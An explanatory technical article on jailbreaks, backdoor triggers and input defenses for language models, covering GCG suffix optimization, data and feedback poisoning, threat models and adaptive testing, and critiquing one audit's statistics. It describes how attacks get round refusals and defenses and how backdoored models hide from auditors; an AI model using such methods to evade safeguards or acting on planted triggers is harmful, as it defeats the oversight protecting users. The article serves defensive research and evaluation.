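# Adaptive attacks on input defenses against jailbreaks and backdoor triggers

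## Jailbreaks, backdoor triggers and the defenses placed in front of a model

An input defense is a check or a rewrite that an operator applies to a prompt before a large language model answers it. Such defenses face two threats, jailbreaks and backdoor triggers. A jailbreak is a prompt written or optimized to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants in the model during training and that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, style or other pattern. The backdoor attacker already knows a prompt that works, while a jailbreaker has to search for one and has not tampered with the model.

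Researchers mostly study jailbreaks and backdoor triggers in separate papers, but the defenses overlap heavily, and sometimes the same program is used against both. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, takes a filter proposed against jailbreaks and applies it unchanged to backdoor triggers.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. After that, they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

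*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained its models to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. This made refusals too sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 model answered a neutrally worded technical question but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded the model based on its answer, multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score so that a clearly unsafe answer earns no reward, however helpful it is.

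Refusal can also depend largely on the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that 96.1% of its answers opened with one of two stock phrases. They then forced the base version of the model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they forced safety-trained models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. They attribute this to how the models are trained. People who write training examples do not write answers that start to comply and then stop, and a model that always opens with a refusal during reinforcement learning almost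 never has to recover from a harmful opening.

Research on model internals also suggests that a model keeps the ability to answer the harmful requests it refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that deleting one direction from a chat model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, largely disables refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), however, finds distinct directions for different categories of refusal, though steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

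### How a jailbreak gets round the refusal

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines the attack with two prompts. The attacker wants an answer to a prompt P, which the model would refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the answer to P′ is on topic for P. The paper gives two reasons why this is possible. The first is competing objectives. Developers also train the model to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict with the safety training. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding or format in which it was never trained to refuse. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tested against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in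 early 2023 and have long since been superseded.

The standard automated attack is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It leaves the harmful request *x* as it is and appends a suffix *s*, a short string of tokens. The algorithm chooses the suffix to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^{\star} \mid x, s),$$

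where *y*★ is an affirmative opening to the answer. Given how much of a refusal sits in the first few tokens, an opening is target enough.

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change them in arbitrarily small steps. GCG uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist promising replacements at every position in the suffix. It then runs the model on a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats. Summing the loss over many requests produces a universal suffix, which also works on requests that weren't used to optimize it. A suffix that Zou and colleagues optimized on 25 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Suffixes from small open models also transferred, very unevenly, to the commercial systems of the time. With several suffixes to try per request, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9%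 to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2.

The GCG loss doesn't reward readability, and the suffixes come out as gibberish. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that the important path runs from the suffix to the few formatting tokens just before the answer. Blocking this path consistently made successful jailbreaks fail. When it was left open, the suffix dominated those tokens and the harmful request contributed almost nothing.

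A semantic jailbreak works through its meaning, using a role-play, an invented persona, a hypothetical, or a goal split across several harmless-looking turns. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) set two conditions for the label. The prompt must be fluent, with perplexity (a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text) in the range of ordinary text. It must also contain no compact run of tokens whose removal would neutralize it.

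An attack can be both optimized and semantic. PAIR, for example, uses one language model to search automatically for arguments that get another to comply, and it needs only a small number of queries. Because it searches over fluent text, its prompts don't need to contain strings of odd tokens. Pratap and colleagues nonetheless group PAIR with the token-level attacks, which is a questionable classification.

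### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Poisoning means planting a backdoor by altering part of the training data. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the resulting training problem as

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\,y) + \mathcal{L}(f(x^{*};\theta),\,y_b)\big].$$

The left-hand loss is computed on clean examples *x* with their proper answers *y*, and the right-hand loss on poisoned examples *x*\*, which contain the trigger, with the attacker's chosen output *y_b*. Training on the sum teaches the model to produce *y_b* when the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. This normal behavior makes the backdoor hard to find.

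The attacker may not need much data to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. They did not test whether such a backdoor survives the safety training that normally follows. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

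Backdoors are harder to plant by other routes, such as human feedback. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator who marks harmful answers as better whenever a trigger is present. Corrupting 0.5% of the ratings was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger appeared. Getting the backdoor into the finished chat model required corrupting around 5%.

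What the trigger does matters a good deal for defense. Some backdoors have one fixed output, such as a set label from a classifier, or at least one fixed behavior: in the experiments of Souly and colleagues the model produced gibberish, or switched from English to German, whatever the prompt was about. Others switch off refusal in general. Rando and Tramèr's trigger acts like an administrator password, and the model then carries out whatever harmful request comes with it. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, point out that this second design defeats a whole family of older defenses, which reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that forces the same output on many different prompts. When the output depends on the request, there is no single output to search for. The only constant is the missing refusal, and Yi and colleagues built a detector on that. (They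 also observe that a universal jailbreak suffix amounts to a "natural" trigger, one that nobody planted.)

A backdoored chat model passes ordinary safety tests because the harmful requests in them don't contain the trigger. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B complied with 98.6% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and 1.4% of those that did not. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 48.3% to 47.2%. An auditor who tested it without the trigger would see only a slightly weaker model that refuses nearly all harmful requests.

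Guessing the trigger is unlikely to work. When Souly and colleagues tested near-triggers, strings that resemble the real trigger, the models mostly behaved normally. Triggers can also take many forms. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists characters, words, sentences, syntax, meaning, writing style, punctuation and patterns spread over several turns of a conversation.

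### Defenses that detect and defenses that rewrite

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) separates input guards, which screen prompts and block the ones they flag, from input modification, which changes the prompt and passes it on. *SoK* (2025), a systematization of the field, similarly distinguishes detection from mitigation. Detectors can mistakenly deny harmless users an answer, while input modification can garble their questions.

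Five techniques account for most of what follows:

- A perplexity filter computes how improbable a language model finds the prompt and blocks it above some threshold.
- Smoothing runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt and combines the results, usually by vote; SmoothLLM does this with random character edits.
- Erasure deletes stretches of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains, so that one of the deletions may strip off the attack and expose the bare harmful request.
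- Paraphrase rewords the prompt with a language model before the target model receives it.
- Masking blanks out random tokens, after which the defense either has a model fill the gaps or compares the results across masked copies.

The categories overlap slightly. Erasure edits the prompt, but only for detection, and smoothing can use paraphrase or masking to make its copies. Nearly every technique also has a counterpart in the backdoor literature, and *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes three. ONION measures how much perplexity changes when each word is removed in turn. Back-translation translates the prompt into another language and back. RAP perturbs the input and looks for a difference in robustness between poisoned and clean text. A fourth, MDP, uses masked copies, and *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* runs it alongside ONION and the borrowed perplexity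 filter.

| Operation | Used against jailbreaks | Used against triggers | What the harmful part must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for perplexity | Perplexity filter | The same filter; ONION | Odd |
| Delete pieces | Erase-and-Check | ONION, word by word | Local |
| Edit at random | SmoothLLM | RAP | Fragile, or at least different in robustness |
| Reword | Semantic Smoothing | Back-translation | Fragile: dependent on exact wording |
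| Mask | Self-Denoised Smoothing | MDP | Local, and sensitive to missing tokens |

The last column shows why both fields ended up with the same tools. A GCG suffix and a rare trigger word are both unusual text. Pratap and colleagues cite a measurement by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. The suffix and the trigger also occupy a small part of the prompt, and both depend on exact wording, as the failure of near-triggers suggests for backdoors.

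Semantic jailbreaks and triggers that consist of a writing style are both exceptions, because they spread their effect over the whole prompt in fluent prose and leave nothing for a perplexity filter to flag or an eraser to cut.

### Counting successes and false alarms

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked requests, that produce the behavior the attacker wants. The rate depends on which is counted. Zou and colleagues report 46.9% for GPT-4 when a request counts as broken if any of several suffixes worked on it, and 34.5% for the best single suffix in the same comparison.

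The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the judge, the method used to decide whether an attack succeeded, so ASRs from different judges are hard to compare. For a backdoor with a fixed output, anyone can check whether that output appeared. For jailbreaks, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases. That rule counts gibberish as a success, along with harmless general answers of the kind OpenAI now trains its models to give. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead used a classifier that grades how well the answer serves the harmful request.

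Detectors need two more measures. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A detector that ranks every attack above every harmless input gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%.

Suppose a detector gives four attacks suspicion scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and four harmless prompts scores of 7, 5, 2 and 1. The attack has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 81%. If the detector blocks anything scoring above 5.5, it stops three attacks and wrongly blocks one harmless prompt, a false positive rate of 25%. If the model complies with the remaining attack, the ASR is also 25%. If the model refuses it, the ASR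 is zero, but the detector didn't stop that attack. Raising the threshold to 7.5 eliminates the false positive but lets two attacks through, so the ASR can reach 50%, while the AUROC stays the same because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

An operator can learn little about a detector from its AUROC alone. Yi and colleagues report an average AUROC above 99.6% for their detector, while Zhang and colleagues report the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 5%, which is closer to what an operator needs to know. Even a 5% rate is high in practice, because a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would block 50,000 of them.

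### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In the example above, the attack that scored 3 got through. An attacker who finds out why it scored 3 may be able to rewrite the other three, which scored 9, 8 and 6, to score lower too. The 25% ASR was measured on these four prompts, so it may not hold once the attacker changes them.

A fixed attack comes from a list or a standard method and is not changed for the defense being tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and optimizes the attack to succeed in spite of it. Running GCG against an undefended model and then trying the finished suffixes on a filtered one is a fixed attack, even though the suffixes were optimized. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), by contrast, wraps each defense around the target during the search, so the answers that guide the search have already passed through the defense. Usage varies, and Wei and colleagues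 call an attack adaptive if the attacker picks the next prompt based on the model's earlier replies, which requires no knowledge of any defense.

Pratap and colleagues deliberately used fixed attacks, with 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources and an attacker who does not know which defense is in place. They argue that being built for harder attacks hardly excuses a defense that fails against off-the-shelf prompts. They are right that such a failure counts against a defense, but it is much less clear what success shows, especially since the defender usually has to commit to a defense before the attacker chooses an attack.

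Success against fixed attacks should predict success against adaptive ones if the defense removes something the attack needs, but not if it reacts to a feature the attack had only because nothing discouraged it. For example, a perplexity filter catches GCG suffixes because they are gibberish, but the GCG loss does not penalize gibberish. Testing the filter on standard GCG suffixes therefore cannot show whether a suffix has to be gibberish to work.

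## State what the defense claims, whom it faces and what it assumes

Before attacking a defense, a tester needs to know what its designers claim. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call this statement a threat model in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). It sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and what the defense guarantees against such an attacker. Without one, they argue, a security claim is either impossible or trivial to refute, because an attacker with no limits can always win.

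Their advice comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Claims are easy to state in that field. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the example of 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than a stated amount and the attacker has full access to the model.

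Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a jailbreaker may write any text, so jailbreaks have no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes in image attacks, and that nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. The designer of an input defense therefore has to specify the harmful requests, the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the false positive rate on ordinary prompts. The judge needs particular care because a defense that uses the judge's own model as its filter would get a perfect score by construction, as Rando and colleagues note.

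The claim also determines what counts as a break. Carlini and colleagues require attackers to stay within the threat model that the defense's designers state. An attack outside it may be useful research, but it doesn't refute the designers' claim. According to Pratap and colleagues, Alon and Kamfonas present their perplexity filter as a defense against statistically unusual strings and acknowledge that it fails on prompts written by people. A role-play prompt that passes the filter therefore doesn't refute their claim, though an operator worried about role-plays would need a different defense.

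### Access, knowledge and budget

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to the target model. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients, which GCG needs. An attacker who sees output scores, the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens, can measure whether a change to the prompt made a compliant opening more likely, but has to find good changes by trial. An attacker who sees only text has to work from the model's answers, as PAIR does. Users of a commercial chatbot usually see only text, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights.

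A defense that withstands attackers who make good use of the model's weights should also withstand attackers without them, but the reverse doesn't follow. Athalye and colleagues take it as a sign that a gradient attack is failing, whatever the merits of the defense, when an attack that ignores gradients does better. Gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend searching over text directly. So a paper that grants the attacker full access but runs only GCG hasn't shown that its defense withstands attackers with full access.

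An attacker's knowledge of the defense is separate from their access to the target. Carlini and Wagner (2017) describe three attackers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained but lacks the trained detector itself, and so builds a substitute and attacks that, hoping the attack transfers. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters.

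*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses four terms for the attacker's knowledge and access, from white-box (full understanding of the model and its defenses) through gray-box and black-box to no-box (no knowledge and no direct access). Researchers have used these terms to mean slightly different things, and Athalye and colleagues prefer to list what the attacker knows: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, randomness, and whether queries return scores or only a label. They think any serious threat model should grant at least the architecture, the training algorithm and queries. For an input defense, the list should also cover the helper model that scores or paraphrases the prompt, the blocking threshold and the distribution of any random edits. It should also state whether the attacker can tell a blocked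 prompt from an ordinary refusal, because an attacker who can will know whether to work on evading the defense or on overcoming the model's refusal.

Researchers in this tradition mostly decline to limit the attacker's computing power. Athalye and colleagues write that if attacking one defense takes one second and attacking another takes ten, the slower one to attack is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues likewise assume ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that real security can rest on the computation an attack requires, as it does in cryptography, but a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors is far too little for that. Limits on computation matter more for text than for images, because text attacks need so much of it. By their figures, GCG needs roughly a quarter of a million queries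 to optimize one short suffix, so a defense that survives a much shorter search may do so only because the search was short.

An operator can limit an attacker's queries, for example by closing an account after a hundred blocked prompts, but cannot stop the attacker from renting more processors. A tester can reasonably include a query limit in the threat model if the operator enforces one.

### Secret designs and secret keys

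An evaluation should assume that the attacker knows the defense, even though many operators never publish theirs. This rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, who held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made it a general design principle for computer systems in 1975. In the passage that Shostack + Friends' *Friday Star Wars* (2005) quotes, they say that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on "the ignorance of potential attackers". Reviewers can then inspect the mechanism without weakening it.

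An operator can replace a leaked password in minutes, but replacing a leaked design means inventing and testing another defense. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some information secret if the defender can easily generate a new secret and an attacker can't extract the current one by querying the system. Random choices made fresh for every input qualify, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector added to every output doesn't, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

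SmoothLLM's random edits pass this test. The operator draws new ones for each prompt, so knowing an old draw doesn't help an attacker, though one who knows the distribution can still optimize for the average draw. A perplexity filter's threshold passes only half of the test. The operator can change the threshold at will, but an attacker who sees which prompts get through can quickly narrow it down. The secret probe in BEAT, the trigger detector that Yi and colleagues built, is another candidate for a key.

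Rando and colleagues concede that obscurity and layers of overlapping safeguards have clearly protected users from harmful content. But they object that the same obscurity prevents outsiders from running rigorous, reproducible tests, and they point to other areas of security where shutting researchers out led to serious breaches. Kerckhoffs's rule governs what a tester should assume, so an operator can follow it and still keep a filter's design private, as long as the people who attack the filter on the operator's behalf get the full design.

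### How adaptive tests became standard, and why that was not enough

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors of adversarial examples from seven recent papers. Six were much weaker than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

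One of the ten shows how easily an adaptive test can mislead. The detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack folded the detector's score into the objective, and it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. They traced the failure to a badly scaled objective. When they instead optimized one image against several randomly thinned copies of the network at once, they succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported an adaptive attack that the defense survived. (It did remain the best of the ten, since the attack had to alter images about five times as much on the harder dataset, though still imperceptibly.)

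A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access. Seven of them worked by making gradients useless, by accident or by design, so standard attacks failed to find adversarial images that were still just as plentiful. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

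The defense closest to today's smoothing defenses resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had attacked a small set of fixed random patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they ruled out an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of patterns at each step, so they didn't have to go through the patterns one by one, and their attack reduced accuracy to zero.

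They also said that an attack counts as adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the designers have completely specified the defense. If the designers then patch the defense, they need a new attack to test it. Carlini and colleagues went further in 2019, writing that tests against non-adaptive attacks are of "very limited utility" and that nothing justifies studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in 2017 solely to show that some detectors failed even against attackers unaware of them. They later regretted not explaining this, because other papers cited their work to support testing against such attackers.

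Researchers increasingly followed this advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by the time they wrote. They then circumvented thirteen defenses from top conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They needed no new tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without working out how the new defense differed. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

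Language-model research then lost much of this progress. Nasr and colleagues judged that by 2025, designers of jailbreak defenses were testing less rigorously than image researchers had a decade earlier, mostly using old lists of prompts or unmodified GCG. When they attacked twelve such defenses more rigorously, they achieved ASRs above 90% on most of them, although most of the published ASRs had been near zero.

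### Who gets to move last

All of this history concerns attackers who act after the defender, as jailbreakers do. The defense is already running, and the jailbreaker can send a prompt, see it fail, change it and try again.

A poisoner can't do this with the trigger, because it goes into the training data, possibly months before an operator deploys the model and picks an input defense. That defense may not have existed when the poisoner chose the trigger. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) examines how this delay helps the defender. In its setting, the defender is a company that scrapes the web for photos to train a face-recognition model, and the attackers are people who alter their photos before posting them, hoping to spoil that model. The paper argues that evasion favors the attacker because the defender has to commit first, but with poisoned photos the company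 moves last. It can study the tool people used and train the model to resist it, or wait for a better training method and apply it to photos it collected years before. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) calls this the defender's "home field" advantage, because attackers can't interfere with what the defender does after they have handed over the data.

The argument looks even stronger for backdoor triggers. Phrases that only resemble the trigger mostly fail to activate the backdoor, so a poisoner whose trigger sets off a filter can't just reword it. The operator can change filters every week.

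The usual reply is that a poisoner only needs to know what defenses tend to look like, not which one will be used. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) mentions two attacks on image models, Gradient Matching and Sleeper Agent, whose designers expected defenders to crop and flip the training images. They accounted for this when optimizing the poison, which stayed effective. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) proposes a more general approach, in which the attacker lists the defender's likely strategies, designs poison for each, and spreads the mixture through the dataset. It acknowledges that the defender can anticipate this too.

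*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* argues that a poisoner cannot prepare for a defense that is random enough. If the defender adds random on-or-off noise to an image with *p* pixels, there are 2^*p* possible patterns, and the poisoner would have to allow for all of them. The same argument failed for random resizing in 2018, and it is no more convincing here, because an attacker can again sample patterns instead of covering them all. Randomness may still hinder the attack. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) reports that including a defense's random changes while optimizing the poison weakened the attack, because the gradients became less useful. Retraining the attacker's own model with the defense switched on, and then optimizing the poison against that model, worked better.

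The argument that defenders have a home-field advantage is also much weaker for input defenses than for training data, because it assumes that the defender holds the poisoned data and controls the training. An operator who has downloaded a finished model has neither, and can only choose among a handful of published techniques, which a poisoner can read about as easily as anyone else. The trigger is fixed by the time of the attack, but the poisoner can still vary its position and the length and style of the rest of the prompt until a prompt gets past the defense.

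A defender moves last only against attacks made before the defense is published. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) models poisoning as a game in which one side commits and the other responds, and treats both orders as realistic. Someone who poisoned a model last year could not have planned for a detector published this year, but the next attacker can read the paper before poisoning a model.

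A fair test of a trigger detector therefore needs two poisoners, one who chose the trigger without knowing about the detector and one who trained the backdoor to evade it. The second is expensive because each revision of the trigger requires another round of training, whereas revising a jailbreak requires only another prompt. Rando and colleagues note that training a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, but it can't show what a backdoor planted during pretraining would do. The expense may partly explain why, as *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* observed in 2021, researchers had applied the adaptive principle less rigorously to poisoning than to attacks on finished models.

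### From an assumption to a predicted failure

An adaptive attacker will first try to violate whatever a defense assumes about attacks, so it's worth writing the assumption down before running any experiments. Pratap and colleagues do this for six defenses. They extract each defense's assumption, ask whether a semantic jailbreak could satisfy it, predict the results if it can't, and then measure them.

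SmoothLLM's robustness theorem assumes that changing a few characters destroys the attack. A role-play prompt keeps its meaning despite a few typos, so every altered copy should still carry the attack, and the vote should return the undefended model's answer however many copies are used. Semantic smoothing has no theorem, so the auditor has to infer its assumption from the design. The defense rewords the prompt while preserving its meaning, which can only help if the attack depends on something other than meaning.

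Pratap and colleagues say they finalized all their predictions before looking at the results. The table gives the predictions for the five defenses they tested on single prompts.

| Defense | What it assumes about the attack | Predicted sign of failure | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | A few character edits destroy it | No protection, however many copies vote | 15.17% |
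| Erase-and-Check | It sits in a short stretch at the end of the prompt | The same ASR at every erasure depth | 13.16% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking and refilling remove it but keep the request | The refill rebuilds the attack, and results follow the model | 10.66% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks it | ASR at or above the undefended rate | 16.00% |
| Perplexity filter | Its text is unusual | Almost no detections at any threshold | 11.53% |

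They ran their 100 public prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to label the answers, and three people checked a subset of the labels. They assume a zero-knowledge attacker, which Carlini and colleagues discourage.

Any improvement in the means can come from only two of the six models. With no defense, Phi-4 complied with 24 of the 100 prompts and Granite 4.1 with 56, while the other four (Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6) already refused all of them.

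The clearest result is that the perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds. The prompts' perplexity was within or below the range of harmless text, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also block most ordinary traffic, as Alon and Kamfonas had warned.

But the same result shows a problem with the rest of the table. A filter that flags nothing sends every prompt to the model unchanged, so the ASR should be the same with and without it, apart from chance differences in the model's answers or the judge's labels. Instead, adding the filter changes Phi-4's ASR from 24% to 11%, Granite's from 56% to 52%, DeepSeek's from 0% to 1.2%, and Gemma's from 0% to 5%.

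Pratap and colleagues don't explain this. They do mention that a token-ratio heuristic "filtered" another 803 records that had no perplexity signal above the threshold. If the heuristic blocked those prompts, that could explain the drop in Phi-4 but not the rise in Gemma, because blocking a prompt never makes a model comply with it. They still count the rises in Gemma and DeepSeek as cases of a defense backfiring. They count three more cases against Erase-and-Check, including DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 11%, although as they describe it, that defense can also only block prompts. So five of the eleven cases behind their conclusion that defenses sometimes make models less safe can't have been caused by the defenses, if the defenses work as described.

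Their most striking claim is that SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's ASR by 14 points, from 24% to 38%, with χ² = 4.58 and p ≈ 0.03. If the silent filter's 11% stands for 11 successes in 100 prompts, the same test gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{200\,(24\cdot 89 - 76\cdot 11)^2}{100\cdot 100\cdot 35\cdot 165} \approx 5.85,$$

or p ≈ 0.016. By the paper's own standard, then, a filter that did nothing had a more significant effect on Phi-4 than SmoothLLM did.

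The 14-point rise under SmoothLLM might be real, but this study can't show it. If the silent filter's runs count as extra undefended runs, Phi-4's true undefended rate is below 24%, and the rise to 38% is larger than the paper reports. But 24% and 11% are uncomfortably far apart for two measurements of the same rate. Something other than the defense probably changed between the runs, perhaps the model's settings or the judging, and that change could also have produced the 38%.

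The statistics have other weaknesses. The test treats the two sets of answers as independent, although the same 100 prompts produced both, and Pratap and colleagues don't correct for the 30 combinations of model and defense they looked at. The simplest correction would require p below about 0.0017, and the SmoothLLM result is far above that. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because DeepSeek's impossible-looking rise under Erase-and-Check would still pass, with 11 successes in 100 against none (p ≈ 0.0006).

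Under Self-Denoised Smoothing, Granite's ASR fell from 56% to 28%, an improvement twice as large as the 14-point deterioration under SmoothLLM, which the paper calls the largest single-turn effect in the study. Pratap and colleagues attribute the improvement to masking that happened to remove parts of the role-play, and treat it as noise. They may be right, but then it's hard to justify building a case study on a change half that size.

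Some of the confirmed predictions are also weaker than they look. Erase-and-Check's ASR was 13.16% at all three erasure depths, as predicted. But a silent filter can shift a model by 13 points in this study, so such exact agreement suggests that the same answers were counted three times. A prediction that the ASR will be "at or above" the undefended rate is also easy to meet, since a defense that does nothing will meet it about half the time. SmoothLLM should have no effect when its assumption is violated. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos might disturb a weakly trained refusal, and that more typos should then do more damage, but they didn't run that experiment.

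The sixth defense that Pratap and colleagues tested monitors whole conversations. They ran 6,000 attacks against it, each splitting a harmful goal over four turns, and 42.10% succeeded. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the successful attacks, compared with a 93% success rate in its designers' own tests. The designers are only partly responsible for the poor result. They didn't specify how to add up suspicion from turn to turn, so Pratap and colleagues supplied their own rule, and half of the conversations relied on a simple keyword scorer. The audit also reports a false positive rate of 15.1%, calculated on conversations that didn't end in a jailbreak. If those were attacks that the model resisted, as the set-up implies, an alarm was the correct response. Pratap and colleagues didn't run the same attacks without the monitor, so the 42.10% success rate can't show whether it helped.

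The audit's results support a narrower conclusion than the one it states. Perplexity filtering doesn't detect fluent jailbreaks, and the other defenses showed no consistent benefit against them, but the study can't distinguish a modest benefit from a modest harm. With little extra work, the audit could have run the undefended models several times to measure how much the attack success rate varies between runs. It could also have tested each defense on GCG suffixes, which do satisfy the defenses' assumptions, to check that its local copies worked, since a misconfigured defense would also fail to stop role-plays.

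## Test a perplexity filter

A perplexity filter screens prompts using only their perplexity, so an attacker who knows about the filter knows to keep perplexity low. This makes adaptive attacks easy to design. Researchers have tested the filter with and without adaptive attacks and found very different results, including in one case where they used the same attack on the same models.

### What the filter computes

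A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define the perplexity of a prompt *x* with *t* tokens as the exponential of the average loss:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

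A loss of 3 means the model gave the token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 8 means about 0.03%. A perplexity of 55 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 55 equally likely tokens. The scoring model can differ from the model under attack, and many filters use GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

The simplest filter scores the whole prompt at once. Suppose a prompt has 80 tokens of ordinary prose with an average loss of 3, followed by a 20-token suffix with an average loss of 8. Its perplexity is

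$$\exp\left(\frac{80\cdot 3 + 20\cdot 8}{100}\right) = e^{4} \approx 55.$$

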